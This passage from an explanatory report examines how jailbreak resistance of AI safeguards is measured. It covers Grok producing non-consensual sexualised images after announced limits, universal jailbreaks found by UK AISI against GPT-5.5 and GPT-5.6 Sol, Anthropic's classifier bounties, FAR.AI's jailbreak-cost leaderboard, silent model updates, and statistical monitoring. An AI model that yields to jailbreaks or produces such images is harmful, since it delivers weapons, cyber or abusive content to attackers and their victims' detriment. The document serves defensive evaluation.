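A survival curve is accurate only if its records of when each jailbreak stopped working are accurate, and a company's announcement is weak evidence of that. *X.js* (2026) found the same problem in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. Its researchers re-ran published demonstrations of security flaws on the versions that official notices listed as repaired, and 94 still worked. Some of the notices may have named the wrong version. But in two packages, the flaw remained in the latest release, which every notice listed as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

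In early 2026 journalists ran a similar check on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had been asking it to undress women in photographs. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on 14 January the social network X announced new technical limits, which would stop Grok from making sexualised images in public posts on X and restrict it further where such images were illegal.

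Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine journalists then tested Grok. They uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In many prompts, they said the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the dates and counts.

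| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Prompts that produced sexualised images | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the journalists had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", and neither X nor xAI answered questions about what had changed between the two batches.

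The retest shows that Grok still produced these images after the announcement, even without a jailbreak. The fall from 82% to 67% is much weaker evidence that xAI had improved the safeguard in late January. Even if nothing had changed, a gap that large would appear by chance at least one time in ten. The two batches may also have contained different requests. Reuters could not tell whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness.

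Both batches came after the announcement of the January limits, so they cannot show how much the limits achieved. The Independent reports that Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised images in such large numbers. The limits may therefore have worked in public posts while the same requests still succeeded in the chatbot.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised fakes of real women still on Grok's website. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, the site hid when users had made them, though some had appeared on X only days earlier. An undated image may predate the January restrictions, so it is weak evidence that they failed. xAI did not comment, but the images soon disappeared. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to bypassing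 the restrictions were circulating publicly.

Grok is also an awkward example because its makers intended it to produce some adult content. In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the sexualised images. The lawsuits allege that the companies built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

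### Could any set of safeguards be complete?

If fixes keep leaving variants behind, perhaps no list of fixes could cover every variant. In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, publicised a mathematical argument for this by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

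The argument starts from the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because someone can always add harmless text to a harmful prompt. Vassilev then imagines a checker, which accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The statement he gives it is that every computer program that prints a certain blocked prompt, x, is longer than n characters. (He measures length in bits, but the reasoning is the same.)

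Only finitely many programs have n characters or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so there are infinitely many blocked prompts that no program that short can print. Suppose the checker could prove this about one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts such a proof, then prints the prompt it is about. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes few digits to write even when it is huge. For a large enough n, the program would therefore be shorter than n characters, yet it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so for such an n the checker can never prove the statement about any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

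The proof does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. The true statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that prints x, which has no bearing on whether x is harmful. Vassilev also chose x so that the policy already blocks it. The theorem would apply even to a filter that refused every request, and nothing would get past that filter.

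His informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A model that is useful to the historian and the student will sometimes help the thief. This makes perfect safeguards very unlikely in a useful product, though it doesn't prove them impossible.

Vassilev also gives a version of his argument for real models, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. He points out that nobody has the resources to test them all, which makes compiling the list impractical but doesn't prove it logically impossible.

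Even if he is right that some prompt will always work, that prompt may be extremely hard to find and may unlock only one answer. The cost to jailbreak depends on attacks that succeed on at least half of a set of requests. One working prompt does not guarantee that such an attack exists, let alone that it is cheap.

Vassilev stresses that the proof does not give attackers a method for creating jailbreaks, and that new rules can block prompts that beat the old ones. He recommends constantly searching for new jailbreaks, updating safeguards regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, he aims to make finding new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The theorem does not establish whether finding them becomes harder or easier over time.

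## What do repeated expert tests show about the effort needed to break safeguards?

Experts who could break a leading model's safeguards in minutes in 2024 or 2025 now often need hours, at least when they ask for help with biological weapons. They still nearly always succeed. Most of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By the end of 2025, its red team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers.

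### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For each model, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make it comply with a high share of requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

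The 40-fold gap is too large to be explained by a tester working slowly one day, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied a public attack against the earlier model, but had to invent one for the later model. The ten minutes for the earlier model therefore exclude the time someone else spent inventing the attack. The seven hours for the later model could also shrink to minutes if someone published the new jailbreak before the developer fixed it.

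AISI does not name the models or say whether the same company made both. This matters because companies differ a lot. Davies, who works on AISI's red team, gave some of its other times in his December 2025 talk:

| What the team compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse against other harmful requests | 10 minutes (other requests) | 5 hours (biological) |
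| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The effort needed to break safeguards differed by a factor of ten between developers whose models were on the market at about the same time. If AISI's two models came from different companies, some of the 40-fold gap between them could reflect differences between the companies rather than a change over time.

The middle row shows that the effort needed to jailbreak a model depends on the request. Developers have focused most of their effort on a narrow set of biological requests, partly because classifiers built for one topic don't protect against misuse in others. A company's report that its model resisted jailbreaking for hours can therefore be true even if people on social media quickly jailbroke the same model with other requests. Coverage is uneven even within a category, and AISI found that models answered some malicious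 requests without any jailbreak.

The safeguards on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even easier to break, by a factor of about 15 according to the summary of Davies's talk. Users can remove the refusal training and turn off any classifier.

AISI used data from a public competition, in which people attacked many different models, to check whether safeguards improve by themselves as models get smarter. A model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards improve mostly because companies spend money and time on them. If so, the next model won't necessarily be harder to break than the last one.

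AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. It says these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

### The 2026 tests

OpenAI published AISI's results for two of its 2026 models in the models' system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. The results are somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI, which is a reason to believe them.

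OpenAI reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses software tools to carry out long tasks step by step. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version because the copy OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testers, but it does not say whether that version blocked AISI's jailbreak.

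AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, over several rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI had what OpenAI calls "grey box" access, meaning it could see parts of the system that are hidden from users. It could read the exact wording of the policy the safeguards enforce, the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides what to block, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.

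In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. These also did not appear to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill. OpenAI says that before launch it worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

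If the number of hours AISI needed rose from round to round, OpenAI's fixes were making the whole system harder to break. If it stayed level, OpenAI was removing individual jailbreaks and leaving plenty of others that were easy to find. OpenAI says only that jailbreaks were "often developed within hours", which would fit either case.

OpenAI's own measurements suggest that cyber was the weaker area. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The biological and cyber examples may not be equally hard, but the gap is in the direction AISI's results suggest.

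The same system card shows a safeguard weakening slightly from one model to the next. OpenAI tests the model's trained refusals without the monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, against 95.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. Sol also refused far fewer harmless biology questions (1.1%, down from 8.3%), so OpenAI seems to have accepted slightly less safety in exchange for a more useful model. An expert attacking the complete product could easily miss this change, because the monitors might block the extra unsafe answers.

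Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It says that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak, but that someone probably would eventually.

If this is right, AISI failed to break Fable 5's safeguards after breaking those of every system it had tested before. But Anthropic's statement gives only the total hours for all the testers combined. Without knowing AISI's share of those hours or what access it had, readers can't compare the result with the six hours for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also wrote the statement on the day a government order forced it to withdraw the model, when it had a strong incentive to present its safeguards favorably.

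### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic had made a similar claim before, with far more detail. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, it invited 405 people in late 2024 to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,200 to 7,400).

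Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic required about the same detail as an unguarded model, nobody got answers to more than six. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the classifier had flagged the answer as harmful, and a programming error in the software around it then let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments).

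This early version also refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. The test therefore showed that classifiers could withstand many attackers, but not that a version practical enough for everyday use could do the same. Anthropic tested a more practical version mainly with automated attacks. That version blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues revisited this design in January 2026 and compared it with newer ones. Paid testers looked for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

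| System | Queries sent by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | none in the paid programme |

The older design had held for thousands of hours, but testers now found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question. Because this was a new implementation guarding a different model, the result doesn't prove that attackers had learned. It does show that a clean result on one version of a design is weak evidence about the next version.

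Testers found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query in the newer designs, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old design, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in it about one time in four. They found five in the two-stage system over a larger number of queries, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments by then.

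The final system adds a detector that takes little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This standard for a successful attack may be stricter than the half-detail standard Cunningham and colleagues used to count universal jailbreaks in the older systems. If so, part of the improvement comes from the scoring.

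Testers spent 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If every tester had the same chance of success in every hour, and a universal jailbreak took 570 hours to find on average, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be about 5%. The average for testers like these is therefore probably higher than 570 hours.

The last four words matter because a footnote in the same paper says that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* had also reported that government testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak against its safeguards. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Anthropic says it did more than patch that exploit.

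The average bounty hunter achieves less in an hour than a specialist who attacks models for a living. The 405 people invited to the first test would have spent about 12 hours each if all had taken part equally. Successful testers of the later implementation took 27 hours on average to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer everything, so many people in the first test may have stopped too early.

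### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how much money an attacker has to spend. In July 2026 it published results for four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

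They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably more than $14,000 |
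| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably more than $14,000 |

Unlike AISI's hours, these figures come from testing all four models with the same attacks under the same conditions, so they are the best available evidence that the gap between companies is real. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI says that defences already exist against every kind of attack that worked, and that other developers use them.

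The $14,000 figure is an estimate of the least an attacker using this toolkit would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if there is one the toolkit can find. Spending that much might not produce one. A cleverer attacker might also need to spend less, because the headline figures assume someone who puts in little effort. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

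FAR.AI is fairly open about these limits. It tested a representative set of attacks, not every one, and deliberately held some back. It also warns that a model with no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard is not certified as secure.

### Why the results seem to conflict

AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, and FAR.AI found none. The testers define a universal jailbreak differently, which probably explains the different results.

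| Source | What counts as universal |
|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Reliable, detailed answers to the "vast majority" of queries in a domain; the test required all ten |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Success on a majority of queries; the test also reported attacks that answered more than five of eight, and all eight |
| AISI | Works across a range of malicious requests, with accuracy close to an unguarded model's |
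| OpenAI | Works on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each; private testers first had to show success on "multiple examples" |
| Anthropic, on Fable 5 | Bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities |
| FAR.AI | Succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain |

A jailbreak that works on six of eight questions is universal by Cunningham and colleagues' definition, because six is a majority, and it counts as a high-risk vulnerability in their tests. It just misses FAR.AI's threshold, which is more than three quarters. A seventh answer would meet that threshold but not the test that requires all eight.

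The choice of threshold could even reverse the main result of Anthropic's first test. Nobody got more than six of the ten questions answered in full detail. If somebody got six with a single method, that method would count as universal under the definition in Anthropic's later paper, because six of ten is a majority.

But definitions probably don't explain the disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's earlier jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every query supplied, which would meet any of these thresholds for the number of queries. Its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol got the model through long cyber tasks, which is hard to do with a method that fails every few steps.

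The two teams' search methods are a better explanation. FAR.AI recombined known attacks, and OpenAI had presumably trained its safeguards on many of them. AISI employs specialists who invent new attacks. They could also see the classifiers' verdicts and read the monitor's reasoning as they worked, so they could find out why an attempt failed, which an outside attacker has to guess.

OpenAI's automated search suggests that expertise and access matter more than computing power. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's $14,000. The best attack it found solved 10% of the tasks in a cyber security benchmark with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. AISI's testers kept finding jailbreaks within hours, but OpenAI does not give the testers'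 success rate on the same benchmark, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Timing may also have contributed. OpenAI was changing the safeguards while AISI and four private organisations tested them, and the private testing began on 3 June. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July. If it tested the finished product, the safeguards already included fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported.

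Both results can be true. An attacker using known tricks would probably give up on GPT-5.6 Sol and try Grok, while a specialist with inside information could break GPT-5.6 Sol in an afternoon. Most of the people a developer worries about fall between those two, and neither test measures how long they would take. OpenAI says the extra access helps it find and repair weaknesses that real attackers would struggle to discover. That is a good reason to give testers the access, but the access also means that AISI's hours underestimate the time an equally skilled outsider would need.

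Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 is easier to reconcile with AISI's record because Anthropic denied only that anyone had found a method that unblocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. The claim would still be true if testers had broken the safeguards on particular tasks, or had most of a universal jailbreak working at launch. Anthropic itself said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. Franco's jailbreaks were of this narrower kind, using prompts developed for each request and succeeding about 5% of the time against Fable 5.

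FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 agrees with Anthropic's, but the tests differed. The pre-launch testers included specialists, while FAR.AI used an automated toolkit. After the government dispute, Anthropic also redeployed the model with a fix for a weakness that Amazon's researchers had reported, so the safeguards FAR.AI tested in July may differ from those the model launched with.

### The model changes, and so do the testers

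Almost none of these tests measured the same safeguard twice. AISI's 40-fold comparison involves two different models, and so do its tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI has published one round. Cunningham and colleagues tested several designs, mostly one after another. The results show that some new products are harder to break than some older ones were at launch, but they can't show whether a product is easier to break six months after launch than on its first day.

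In the earlier notation, each test gives a rough value of C(v, t), the effort needed to jailbreak version v at date t, but the next test changes both v and t. If AISI had retested the earlier of its two models on the day it tested the later one, the comparison between products would have been much clearer because the date would have been the same. Retesting the later model today, with everything AISI has learned since, would show whether jailbreaking it still takes seven hours.

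The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from OpenAI, which ran the same automated attack again after improving its safeguards. The attack's success rate fell from 10% to zero. This pre-launch test shows a safeguard getting stronger against one attack, but a variant might still get through, as with the forum jailbreaks of 2023.

The testers also get better, as Davies said of his own team. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software now does work that an expert used to do by hand, the expert will need fewer hours even if the safeguards haven't changed, so a fair comparison would also have to include the cost of computing.

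If AISI's experts improved during the six months between their two models, the later model's safeguards were even stronger relative to the earlier one's than the 40-fold figure suggests. The same improvement could make an unchanged safeguard look weaker in a later test. That would count as attacker learning only if criminals have learned the same things. AISI doesn't publish its best attacks in usable form, so its experts are probably much more skilled than most criminals.

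Changes in testers' access also make the results hard to compare. AISI needed six hours to break the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and "hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says it gave testers unprecedented access to the internals of its safeguards for GPT-5.6. If AISI could see much more the second time and still needed about as long, the safeguards may have improved considerably. The published figures aren't enough to separate the effect of greater access from that of any improvement in the safeguards.

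AISI depends on developers for early and privileged access to models, and they don't always grant it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had worked on earlier Anthropic models at several stages of development. AISI may still test such a model later, but it would then be comparing the hours needed to break its safeguards after release with figures from tests of other models before release, when the developer was still fixing what the testers found.

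## How can a safeguard in use be monitored for change?

Monitoring a safeguard means testing the same product repeatedly in the same way, which almost none of the expert tests did. Such testing is difficult because companies change products without saying so, attackers improve, and a judge's mistakes can look like a change in the product.

### Silent updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get, when the company doesn't both disclose it and link it to a named version and date. The company might retrain the model, edit its standing instructions (the system prompt), adjust a classifier or send some requests to another model. Quietly loosening a classifier would count even if the model stayed the same.

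The best-known early evidence that products change in this way is a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues. Between March and June, the share of plain sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. The study also shows how a fixed test can mislead. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code. With this extra text removed, the share rose over the same period, from 52% to 70%.

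OpenAI offered both dated versions at the same time, so the researchers could also run each version twice and compare its answers. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). Most of the 27% was therefore a real change between versions rather than variation between runs. *ChatLog* (2023) tried to catch changes between dated versions by asking ChatGPT fixed sets of questions every month, and some sets every day.

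Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine AI companies disclose about their versions.

| What the company provides | Companies (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A list matching general model names to dated versions | 2 |
| A way to confirm that users get the model the company evaluated | 0 |

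A general model name can point to a new model at any time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the companies run a chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated version its chatbot uses. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

Providers also withdraw old model versions, which makes results hard to reproduce. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, though Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. A researcher could have repeated a test there, but another host may use different safeguards. For example, Microsoft adds its own content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

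### The programme, step by step

Testers should start by recording the dated model name, the time, the type of account, the reasoning setting and whether they used the website or the API. If they can, they should track results under both a dated name, which is supposed to refer to a fixed version, and the general name that most customers use. If results change only under the general name, the company has probably pointed it at a new model.

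A cheap check can run between full tests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the log probabilities that some services return, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible word fragment. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes. Hourly checks of one product would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they considered.

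Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, return these numbers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of that kind. Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether its safeguards have weakened. They could also miss a change to a separate classifier that does not respond to harmless test prompts. Testers can best use them to decide when to run a full round of testing early.

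The main test is a fixed, private set of prompts sent at regular intervals, such as monthly. It should include plain harmful requests, known jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look similar, which show whether refusals have simply increased overall. It also needs some scripted long conversations, because single messages can't show whether a safeguard weakens as a conversation goes on. Testers should report each topic separately. In Kaplan's trial, the average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven had shifted clearly.

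Fixed prompts can't detect attacker learning, so each round also needs a fresh attack effort of fixed size. Testers of similar skill might get 40 paid hours to find the best attack they can, using anything public by then. If they succeed sooner than the last team did, either the product has weakened or attackers have learned. Trying old and new attacks on old and new versions can separate the two, as in this invented example:

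| Success rate | January version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack found in January | 60% | 15% |
| Best attack found in July | 65% | 60% |

Results on the fixed set would improve from 60% to 15%. But the July attack works about equally well on both versions, so attackers have found a method that would have worked all along, and the company has not weakened the product. AISI's hours and the dollar costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* would be easier to interpret over time if the testers could fill in all four cells.

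Judges should score the answers without knowing which round they came from. Testers can mix in saved answers from earlier rounds, and if the scores for those change, the judge has changed. This can easily happen when the judge is a commercial model, so it is better to use an open model and keep a copy. Hiding the round won't always work, because the answers themselves can reveal it. GPT-4's answers to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023, and a human judge would soon have noticed the difference.

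### What only the company can see

The last step is to compare the test results with the company's own signals, which are hard to interpret on their own. A rise in classifier blocks could mean more attacks or a stricter threshold, and a fall could mean that attackers have given up or that they have found something the classifier misses. If the classifier still blocks the same share of the fixed prompts, the change in blocks probably comes from what users are sending and not from a change in the threshold.

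Reviewers can look for harmful answers that the classifier missed, but these may be very rare. If one conversation in 100,000 contains such an answer, reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations have less than a 10% chance of finding any. They would probably find more by focusing on conversations that the classifier almost blocked.

A company can use payment details or similar behaviour to link accounts that belong to the same person. It can then count attempts per attacker and see when a jailbreak spreads to people with no connection to its inventor, which is good evidence that attackers are learning. Submissions to a bounty programme also show what attackers can do, but the number of submissions depends on how much the company pays and how many people take part. The hours spent per valid submission would be a better measure, if participants reported them honestly.

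| Part of the programme | Product change | Attacker learning | Erosion within a conversation | Shift in stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed single messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed long conversations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fresh attack effort | Only if tried on old versions too | Yes | If testers may use long conversations | No |
| Company's own signals | Partly | Yes, if accounts are linked | Yes, from full logs | Partly, from what users obtained |

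None of these parts measures a shift in stakes well. Measuring one would require experts to reread saved answers from time to time and judge how much those answers would help an attacker who also has current tools.

Outsiders usually can't see blocks, bans, system prompts, classifier settings or which model handled a request. They also may not be allowed to test the safeguards. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly forbids it, while the other five ban competing uses in broad language. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test in good faith.

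A company that watches for harmful requests may also treat a tester's account more strictly after it has sent a thousand of them. The success rate would then fall for the testers but not for other users. Testers could avoid this by using new accounts for each round, but that might break the company's rules. An agreement with the company would solve that problem, but the company would then know which accounts belong to the testers and could apply stricter safeguards to them.

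### How many prompts a round needs

Suppose the success rate of a fixed set of attacks doubles from 2% to 4%. The number of independent prompts needed in each round to detect this is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 2%, p₂ is 4% and p̄ is their average, 3%. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The answer is about 1,140 prompts, of which about 23 would succeed in the first round and 46 in the second.

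Changes are harder to detect in safer products because fewer attacks succeed. Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700 prompts per round. A result of "no change" also needs a margin of error. If 23 of 1,140 prompts succeed in each round, the true rate could still have risen by about 1.1 percentage points, more than half of the original 2%.

Testers can't get 1,140 independent prompts by rewording a few questions. Kaplan wrote six versions of most of his questions, but he treats each question as the independent unit because answers to its versions tend to agree. If 190 questions had six versions each and the correlation between versions was 0.5, the 1,140 prompts would be equivalent to only about 326 independent ones. Using the same questions in every round makes changes easier to detect, because easy and hard questions then affect both rounds equally.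 Kaplan cites work in which comparing results question by question was several times more powerful.

### The judge's mistakes

Now suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. The measured rate is

0.90 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% = 1.8% + 1.96% ≈ 3.8%.

Over half of the reported successes are false, even though the judge is right about 98% of the time.

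Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter less when testers compare two rounds, because a constant bias cancels out. This is mostly right. If the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the rate measured with this judge rises from 3.8% to 5.5%, an increase of 1.7 points instead of 2. But the false flags add noise, and detecting the measured rise takes about 2,240 prompts per round, compared with 1,140 with an error-free judge.

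The judge's bias cancels only if it stays constant. If the judge starts wrongly flagging 4% of non-failures while the product's true failure rate stays the same, the measured rate rises to 5.7%, a bigger jump than the real doubling produced. A small change in how the product words its refusals could cause this shift in the judge, since judges often disagree about borderline answers, as they did in ADVERSA and JailMeter.

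Having people read every answer that the judge flags would help. With 1,140 prompts, there would be about 43 flagged answers, which could be read in an afternoon. If the readers removed all the false flags, about 1,270 prompts per round would be enough. They would still miss the tenth of real successes that the judge never flagged, so they should also read a sample of the other answers.

### When to raise an alarm

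Testers who run a significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm. Suppose they send 200 prompts a week and people confirm each success. If the true success rate stays at 2%, about four prompts will succeed in a typical week, and an alarm triggered by eight or more successes will go off falsely about once every 20 weeks.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over several weeks instead. If the testers want to detect a doubling to 4%, which means eight successes a week, they can take six as the halfway point. Each week they add the number of successes minus six to a running total, and they reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative:

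Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 6)

Here xₜ is the number of successes in week t. The testers raise the alarm when G reaches seven.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The alarm comes in week 7. If the prompts are independent and the rate stays at 2%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 900 weeks. If the rate doubles, the rule raises an alarm after about four weeks on average. A rule that raised an alarm only when a single week had at least 12 successes would have a similarly low rate of false alarms but would take about nine weeks to detect the doubling.

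False alarms add up across products. A team that tracked ten topics on each of five products would keep 50 running totals and could expect a false alarm about every 18 weeks. Testers should also estimate the starting rate from several rounds, because if it was really 3% rather than 2%, the total would probably reach seven within a few months even if the safeguard had not changed.

To find the cause of an alarm, the testers should check whether the judge has changed, then repeat the test on the older dated version if the company still offers it.

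### A standard method

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, has come closest to a standard method for measuring resistance to jailbreaks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) set out version 0.7 of the method in February. Testers send a product a plain harmful request, then the same request inside a jailbreak, and the same judge scores both answers. The "Resilience Gap", which version 0.5 introduced, is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share under attack. In MLCommons' tests with version 0.5, all 39 models did worse under attack than on their ordinary safety rating.

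Version 0.7 mainly adds a classification that assigns each attack to exactly one type, according to how it works. Benchmarks report on a fixed first tier of representative types. This prevents a change in the mix of attacks from making an unchanged product look safer or weaker.

Version 0.7 includes no scores, and MLCommons calls it "not a Benchmark release". Maple and colleagues explain that they had not measured the judges' accuracy separately for each type of attack. A judge with good average accuracy might still fail badly on one type, which would make comparisons between products misleading.

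The first full run came in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. They used 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the judge couldn't score it properly. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

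The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harm as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it can still score 2 for practical help. Each category has its own rules for turning the two scores into a verdict.

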